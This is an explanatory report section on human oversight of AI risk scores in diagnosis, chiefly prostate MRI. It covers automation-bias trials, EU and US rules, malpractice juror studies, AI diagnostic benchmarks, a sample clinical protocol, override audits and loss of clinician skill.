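People may check advice more carefully if they know they will answer for the result, and less carefully if they think someone else shares the blame. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this on 96 Chinese physicians in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination, rated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis from ChatGPT. If the two diagnoses differed, physicians could change their own.

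A control group read nothing about responsibility. A second group read that the physician was fully responsible, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The last group received reminders of their accountability specifically when they disagreed with the AI. Liu and Wu call this dynamic responsibility.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
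|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible, as many hospitals do, made no clear difference. Telling them that responsibility was shared equally made their confidence much less realistic. Their accuracy was also lower, but this could be due to chance. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (confidence interval 4 to 21).

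The result is promising but odd. Accuracy before the AI's advice was similar in all groups, so the differences must have arisen afterwards. Yet the equal-sharing and reminder groups changed their answers about equally often and finished 22 points apart. They must have changed different answers, but it is unclear from the trial why. Liu and Wu also did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, so the reminders may have worked simply by making the physicians stop and think.

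Physicians who received the reminders also agreed with ChatGPT more often than the control group did, so the reminders should not be described as reducing reliance on AI. These physicians seem to have become better at using advice, but the main results don't separate the cases that ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong. A reminder that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree also does nothing when both make the same mistake. In the trial, physicians whose diagnosis matched ChatGPT's went straight to the next case.

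The trial needs repeating because it had only 24 physicians per group. Liu and Wu registered their plan before collecting data, but added it to a clinical trial registry only later. They warn that staff might start to ignore the reminders over time. The risk would be greatest with software that disagrees often, such as the breast screening program in GEMINI.

Malpractice law may encourage over-reliance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice case. A radiologist who believes this has a reason to accept a high score she would otherwise dismiss, regardless of the reminder on her screen.

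### What a clinic can adopt now

Most of these remedies have little evidence from the setting in which a urologist or radiologist would use an AI risk score.

| Remedy | Cases in the main test | What the AI gave | Errors included on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Written, with chest X-rays | Disease predictions | Yes |
| Comparison cases | Chest X-rays | A diagnosis | Yes |
| Withholding | Written, with chest X-rays | Scores from 0 to 100 | Yes |
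| Confidence cues | Written | Language-model answers | Yes |
| Judging first | Written | Language-model answers | No |
| Reminders of responsibility | Written | Language-model answers | No |

Of the remedies in the table, only withholding was clearly tested with numeric scores for disease. The findings on cues, order and responsibility come from tests of language-model advice on written cases. A physician can check a language model's diagnosis and argument against the facts of the case. A score of 40% comes with no argument, so a physician has less to check and may respond differently to the same remedy.

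Recording a first judgement, as in the earlier procedure for disagreements, is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. For an AI risk score, the record should include a probability as well as a grade. The urologist might write "15%" for the 64-year-old, open the score, and then write her revised figure.

The clinic can add a short prompt when the score and the clinician's first judgement fall on opposite sides of the biopsy threshold. The clinician should have to give a reason for keeping or changing the decision, since a box that staff can tick without thinking is unlikely to help. Showing the prompt only in these cases limits interruptions. It can't catch mistakes that the score and the clinician share, so some cases where they agree should also go to a second reader.

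Software should withhold a score when there is a known technical reason to distrust it, and should state the reason. A clinic should not hide scores just because they are near the cut-off until it has run a local test that counts missed cancers. It should also wait to use coloured signals from other models until they have been tested with an imaging score and real errors. Explanations help users find the area the software marked, but a clinic should not count them as a safeguard against wrong scores.

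The clinic can then use the records to test whether these measures work locally. For each patient, it can calculate the squared difference between the urologist's probability and the outcome, counting significant cancer as 1 and its absence as 0. If she moves from 15% to 30% and the man has significant cancer, the squared error falls from 0.72 to 0.49. If he doesn't, it rises from 0.02 to 0.09. A single rise doesn't prove that her revision was a mistake, because 70% of men correctly given a 30% risk won't have significant cancer. The average over a few hundred patients is more informative.

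The clinic should calculate that average separately for scores that raised the urologist's estimate and scores that lowered it. If her revisions after high scores increase the average error, she is probably giving those scores too much weight, or the scores are too high for local patients. A calibration check can show which is happening. For low scores, the clinic also needs follow-up results from the men who never had a biopsy.

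## Defining what the human overseer does

Someone has to record first judgements, settle disagreements and audit the results, and needs the time and authority to do so. Hospitals and lawmakers tend to call all of this "human oversight", but the phrase covers at least four jobs, and a person who does one well may be unable to do another. For example, a radiologist who reads every scan carefully can't tell from her own cases that the software now flags twice as many men as it did last year.

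### Four jobs with one name

| Job | What the person must see | Time and skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding each case | The scan, the history, the score and what went into it | A full reading, by someone who could do it without the software | To depart from the score without asking permission |
| Reviewing flagged cases | The flagged images, the marks and how often such flags prove right | Extra time for each flag, and experience of the software's usual false alarms | To order further tests |
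| Arbitrating disagreements | Both opinions with reasons, and earlier scans | Longer than an ordinary reading, by a senior reader who gave neither opinion | To overrule either side |
| Supervising the system | Flag rates, overrides and outcomes for whole groups of patients | A few protected hours a month, and some statistics | To suspend the software at once |

Each job can turn into a formality. Suppose a hospital allows radiologists 20 minutes to read a prostate MRI, then cuts this to five once the software drafts the report. The radiologist still signs the report and officially decides every case, but five minutes is too short for her to form her own opinion.

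Reviewers of flagged cases face a different problem, because nearly all the flags are wrong. In the Scottish GEMINI study, senior readers looked at 1,345 mammograms that only the AI had flagged, and those women had 11 known cancers. Someone who dismissed every flag without looking would have been right about 99% of the time, so a reviewer's overall accuracy is a very poor measure of whether she is paying attention. A hospital could test her attention by adding a few old scans with known cancers to the flagged cases. Reviewers also see only what the software flags, so they can't catch tumours it misses.

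Arbitration fails when one of the conflicting judgements is the arbitrator's own. In the German safety-net study, the radiologist who had judged the mammogram normal also decided whether to accept the alert. Arbitration also fails if the panel receives two grades without the reasons for them, since it then has little basis for choosing between them except seniority.

Whether the supervisor can stop the software in practice depends on what the hospital has done with the staff time the software saved. In the MASAI trial, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the control group. A department that cut its radiologists' hours by that much could not read all its scans if it switched the software off. Staff need to have practised a fallback and agreed in advance what would trigger a shutdown, or the person in charge will keep putting off the decision to wait for more data.

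### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal account of these duties. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
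- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

Monitoring for malfunctions and stopping the system are mainly jobs for a supervisor, while the other items on the list apply to anyone deciding about a patient. Awareness of automation bias gives little protection, since flawed AI answers misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in using AI. The list also omits automation neglect, which was the more common error among the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, so a single doctor may act on a medical score.

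Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the text as originally adopted. The hospital must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A radiologist whose managers send her 50 flags a day without giving her extra time to review them could cite the oversight requirement.

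But she could not do so yet, because these rules do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, and the law firm CMS lists medical devices among those products. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period.

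The duties may change again before 2028. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit requirements that device law already covers equally well. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the Omnibus became law, describes a separate proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. The Omnibus has also softened the rule on staff training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The Act does not apply to English hospitals.

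US rules depend first on whether the software is a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from that category in 2016, and that the FDA revised its interpretation of the exclusion on 6 January 2026. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decision, and must allow the professional to review the basis for its recommendation independently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision leaves many of the FDA's earlier policies in place.

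A score computed from an MRI scan fails the criterion on images, so it remains a device even if a radiologist reviews it carefully. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute confirms this in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, and expects little change for traditional radiology AI. A calculator that uses only a man's age, PSA and family history could pass the criterion on images, but would then have to meet the criterion on independent review.

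Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA warns of automation bias, meaning that clinicians may rely too much on software recommendations, especially when time is short. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider both how urgent a decision is and how far the software automates it. Arnall Golden Gregory writes that software for urgent decisions is still a device, but the National Law Review notes that the FDA deleted most of the language saying so and may have left the rest in by mistake. The disagreement matters little for a prostate biopsy, which can usually wait a few days. The guidance determines which software the FDA regulates, but a hospital still has to decide who the overseer is.

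Professional bodies fill part of that gap. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, suggests ways to monitor a tool's stability and safety in use, and to judge whether it is fit to work autonomously. This guidance is more for the supervisor than for the person reading the scan. For clinicians in general, the American College of Physicians holds that AI should not displace a physician's judgement, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA.

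### Who may be liable

A patient harmed by a wrong decision might sue the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer. The claim against the clinician usually depends on whether a reasonable colleague would have done the same. A hospital is more exposed to liability if it never checked how the score performed locally or gave its reviewers no time. A manufacturer is more exposed if the product was defective or the instructions were misleading. The legal details differ between countries. Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how ordinary people would judge the clinician.

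Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that a control group read nothing about AI, while four other groups read different versions of what the software had found. When the software had detected the abnormality and the radiologist had not, 72.9% held the radiologist liable, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by the software vendor AZmed. This suggests that overruling a correct AI could hurt a radiologist's defence in court.

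Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. But when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the abnormality, their agreement gave the radiologist little protection, according to the medical podcast Code & Cure.

A later experiment by the same group tested whether the order of reading matters. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports on 282 mock jurors who considered a missed brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and found no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result and found no bleed either time.

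| What the radiologist did | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read once, after seeing the AI's flag | 74.7% |
| Read before and after seeing the flag | 52.9% |
| Read without AI (comparison figure) | 56.3% |

If the researchers split the jurors evenly, the 22-point gap between the two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologists whom jurors punished had overruled the AI's finding, although AuntMinnie describes them as seeming to rubber-stamp it. They lacked evidence that they had formed an opinion independently, so recording a first reading may protect the radiologist legally as well as clinically. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein accepts that reading twice takes longer, and leaves each practice to decide whether the protection is worth the time.

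AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. A hospital's own figures could therefore help its radiologists, because a dismissed flag looks less damning once the court knows that about 99 in 100 such flags were false alarms.

These volunteers read short descriptions and heard no witnesses or opposing lawyers, so the percentages are not a forecast of real verdicts. Both cases also involved a missed abnormality, so we can't infer from them how jurors would judge a urologist who followed a wrong high score and gave a healthy man an infection through an unnecessary biopsy. If clinicians expect blame mainly for missed disease, a high score gives them a reason to do the biopsy, while a low score offers little legal protection if they defer it. This incentive works against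 the prostate decision-support model's aim of reducing biopsies.

### Should the clinician have the final word?

The usual argument for leaving the final judgement to a clinician is that she has information the software lacks. She may know that the patient moved during the scan, or that his brother died of prostate cancer. She also has to find out how he weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy, which no score includes. Someone must also be accountable for the decision.

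Another argument is that people and software make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining physicians with language models did better than either alone. The researchers pooled the answers with a formula, so the result supports using both opinions but does not show whether the physician should be the one to combine them.

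The case against physician oversight comes from studies in which the AI alone did at least as well as physicians who could use it. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that this has happened on complex reasoning tasks but notes that these tasks leave out much of clinical practice. The JAMA summary by epocrates raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate, because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model.

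Suppose the software makes the right yes-or-no decision for 90% of patients and the clinician for 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are right for 72% of patients and both are wrong for 2%. They disagree about the other 26%, with the software right for 18% and the clinician for 8%, so the software is right in 69% of disagreements.

| How the disagreements are settled | Decisions that are right overall |
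|---|---|
| The clinician's first opinion always wins | 80% |
| The clinician picks the right side half the time | 85% |
| The software always wins | 90% |
| The clinician picks the right side 80% of the time | 93% |

So giving the clinician the final decision improves on the software alone only if she picks the correct answer in more than 69% of their disagreements. She has to be good at recognising when the software is wrong, even if she is no better than it at reading scans. This is a separate skill that her training may never have covered. The figures would change if her errors and the software's overlapped, and a real calculation should count missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies separately.

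Zwaan and colleagues (2026) propose a framework that assigns roles to clinicians and AI according to their relative performance. The principle is sensible but hard to apply. For the prostate pathway, a hospital would need results for the urologist alone, the model alone and the urologist using the model, all from similar local patients and at the same biopsy threshold, and few hospitals have even two of these.

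The answer may also differ between groups of patients. When the MRI shows PI-RADS 5, nearly everyone recommends a biopsy, so it hardly matters who decides. The model of Sushentsev and colleagues seemed to help most at PI-RADS 3, so the case for giving it more weight in the decision is stronger there, though that evidence rests on four cancers. The model also reverses the usual roles, because the software combines the evidence, including the radiologist's grade. Even if a model estimates a man's risk better than his urologist does, that doesn't justify letting it set his threshold for biopsy.

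### An AI that chooses its own tests

Most AI risk scores use results that a person decided to collect. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system that also chooses which evidence to collect. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and which examination findings matter, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive. For a man with a raised PSA, a system like this could decide whether the next step should be a repeat blood test, an MRI or nothing.

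The researchers turned past cases into exercises in which the physician or the AI began with a little information about the patient and had to ask for the rest. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how a language model called the Gatekeeper held the case file and released each result on request. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the documented one. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives the main results.

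| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department records | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The 36.1% is for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. Without them the figure was 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The system was 2.3 times as accurate as physicians with these references, which is the fairer comparison, and almost four times as accurate as those working from memory. A cheaper version got 81% of the complex cases right, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. MAI-DxO also asked more about patients' medical backgrounds before it chose tests.

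The AI's lead of more than 30 points on ordinary hospital patients is strong evidence that AI can do more than give clinicians a risk score. The emergency cases matter more here than the journal's, which are obscure and which a generalist would normally refer to a specialist.

The physicians in the simulation worked as individuals, so nobody knows how the system compares with a team of specialists. The journal's cases each had a diagnosis to find, and the emergency patients were ill enough to be admitted to hospital. By contrast, most men with a raised PSA have no significant cancer, and the main danger for them is unnecessary testing. An AI that is excellent at diagnosing sick patients might still order too many tests for healthy people. Simulated tests also cause no pain or infection, and simulated patients never forget symptoms or refuse biopsies. EconoTimes points out that the cases could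 not be used to measure the quality of treatment or patient outcomes.

Another study, also in *Science*, is a little closer to practice. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes how researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model on cases that included the records of emergency patients the hospital had already treated. They compared diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Its advice played no part in those patients' care. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, but has given no start date.

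None of these results transfers directly to a prostate MRI score, which does a narrower job and has its own errors. But they weaken the assumption that a clinician must always be the one to combine the evidence, and they are a good reason to write protocols that allow roles to change as local results come in.

### A sample protocol for the prostate pathway

The one-page protocol below sets out the roles. It assumes the hospital has already validated the score on its own patients. The numbers are examples for a hospital to replace, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

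1. **Who gets a score.** The software analyses first prostate MRIs only. It gives no score after earlier prostate treatment, to men with a known cancer, or when a hip implant or movement has spoiled the images. The screen then displays the reason and the words "No score does not mean low risk".

2. **First reading.** The radiologist records the PI-RADS grade and the position of anything suspicious, and locks the entry. Only then can she open the score and marks.

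3. **Second look.** She checks every mark and either accepts it or names a harmless explanation. Both readings stay in the record.

4. **Estimate.** The urologist writes down a probability of significant cancer, using the locked PI-RADS grade, the PSA density and the man's history. He then opens the score and writes a revised probability.

5. **Decision.** He offers a biopsy if the revised probability is at least 10%, or at whatever threshold the man has chosen. Only a senior urologist may defer a biopsy, after speaking to the man. A specialist nurse may book one but not defer one. Nobody may defer a biopsy for PI-RADS 4 or 5 because of a low score alone.

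6. **Reason.** If the decision goes against the score, the urologist records whether the cause was missing information, a fault in the score or the man's own preference, and adds a sentence of detail.

7. **Panel.** Two radiologists who have not read the scan meet a urologist every week. They take marks that nobody has accepted or explained, grades that changed at the second look, men for whom counting or ignoring the score would change the decision, and high scores followed by a negative biopsy. They also take one in 20 of the remaining cases at random.

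8. **Follow-up.** A deferral takes effect once the clinic has booked the next PSA test and recorded the rest of the man's follow-up plan.

9. **Stopping.** Any clinician may disregard the software for one patient. The supervising radiologist may suspend it for everyone without further approval, and must do so if the monthly share of high scores rises or falls by half. The department then returns to ordinary reading.

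The urologist starts from the locked grade because a grade revised at the second look may already reflect the score, and adding the score to it would then count the score twice. Changed grades go to the panel for the same reason.

The protocol requires more seniority to defer a biopsy than to book one because a missed cancer may stay hidden for years, while an unnecessary biopsy produces a result within weeks. This rule and the legal incentive both favour biopsy, so the hospital needs to check whether its staff are overriding low scores too often.

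#### What the patient hears

The 64-year-old should hear a frequency, the part the software played and what remains uncertain. If his urologist recommends a biopsy at an estimated risk of 12%, she might tell him:

"Of 100 men here with results like yours, about 12 have a cancer that needs attention, and 88 don't. A computer program helped us work that out. The radiologist looked at your scan first, without the program. A biopsy has about a 2% risk of infection, and it can miss a cancer. If we wait, you may have a cancer that we haven't found, so you would need regular blood tests."

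The overseer should avoid quoting the raw score to the patient, because he may take it for a percentage or a grade. If she has overruled the score, she should tell him so and explain why, since this could affect his choice and he may read it in his records anyway. She could say, for example, "The program rated your scan as suspicious, but it marked a band of normal muscle." She should tell him before the decision, not in a letter afterwards, so that he can ask for a second opinion.

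### Auditing overrides by outcome

Hospitals often count how many scores their clinicians override, but the count alone can't show whether the overrides were right. To judge that, an audit has to separate the patients sent for biopsy despite low scores from those whose biopsies were deferred despite high scores, and find out which patients in each group had cancer. If the biopsy threshold is 10% and the urologist's overrides were right, the cancer rate should be above 10% in the first group and below 10% in the second.

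In this invented audit, the decision went against the score for 100 men. The last column uses the net benefit calculation, in which nine unnecessary biopsies offset one significant cancer.

| Override | Men | Significant cancers | Effect compared with following the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy despite a low score | 60 | 9 (15%) | Gain worth 3.3 cancers |
| Biopsy deferred despite a high score | 40 | 8 (20%) | Loss worth 4.4 cancers |

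The net benefit of the 60 extra biopsies was 9 − (51 ÷ 9), or about 3.3 cancers. For the 40 deferrals, it was (32 ÷ 9) − 8, or about −4.4. The net effect of all the overrides was therefore equivalent to missing about one cancer. An audit that reported only this total would suggest that urologists should override less, which is wrong for the extra biopsies, where they were good at spotting danger that the score had missed. The harm came from the deferrals, where they were too ready to explain away high scores.

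The results for the deferrals take much longer to arrive. Suppose follow-up has found only two of the eight cancers after a year. The deferred group would then seem to have a cancer rate of 5%, and the deferrals would look like a gain worth 2.2 cancers. The hospital should therefore repeat the audit as more cancers are found. If follow-up finds the cancers early enough to treat, the deferrals did less harm than the table implies.

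Even complete results from one year may be too few. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 27% for 9 cancers in 60 men, and about 9% to 36% for 8 in 40. Both intervals include the threshold, so this hospital should gather more cases or pool its cases with those of neighbouring hospitals before it changes anyone's powers.

Some overrides have nothing to do with the score's accuracy, because a man at high risk may reasonably decline a biopsy. The protocol records his preference as a separate reason for the override so that auditors can exclude such cases.

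An audit of overrides also misses cases in which the clinician was right at first and changed his mind after seeing the score. The hospital can find the men for whom the urologist changed his mind because he records a probability before he opens the score. Suppose he planned 30 biopsies but deferred them after seeing low scores, and five of the men (17%) later proved to have significant cancer. That rate is above the threshold, so his first judgement would have served the men better as a group, yet an audit of overrides would count all 30 cases as agreement. Comparing his judgements before and after he sees the score gives the best local evidence of automation bias that a hospital is likely to get.

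Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake, because staff can meet it by overriding scores at random or by never overriding them, and neither helps patients. A sudden change in one clinician's rate is still worth discussing with that clinician.

### Loss of skill

Final human judgement is useful only while the human can still judge without the software. The best-known evidence on whether that ability fades comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction with those done without AI afterwards. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (confidence interval for the fall 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

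The doctors were experienced, so inexperience can't explain the fall, and a drop of a fifth within months is alarming if the AI caused it. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI and then tested them without it, as a proper experiment would. Finding a polyp in live video is also a different task from grading a prostate scan. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the score gets more unaided practice than a doctor who has marks on the screen throughout.

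Trainees are a separate concern because they may never acquire the skill. If software takes over the easy scans, they see fewer normal prostates and have less chance to learn how varied normal tissue can be. But a trainee who commits to a grade and then sees the software's marks gets feedback on every case, which few teaching hospitals could otherwise provide. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether trainees have to commit to a grade before they see the marks.

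A hospital can use the locked first readings to monitor loss of skill at little cost. Each year it can calculate the share of significant cancers that radiologists graded PI-RADS 3 or higher before they opened the software. With 80 cancers a year, a fall from 90% to 80% could be due to chance, so it may take two or three years to confirm a decline. The share may also fall without any loss of skill if radiologists read less carefully because they know the software will follow. Occasional sessions with the software switched off would help distinguish less careful reading from lost skill. They would also let staff practise the fallback that the supervisor needs before stopping the system.
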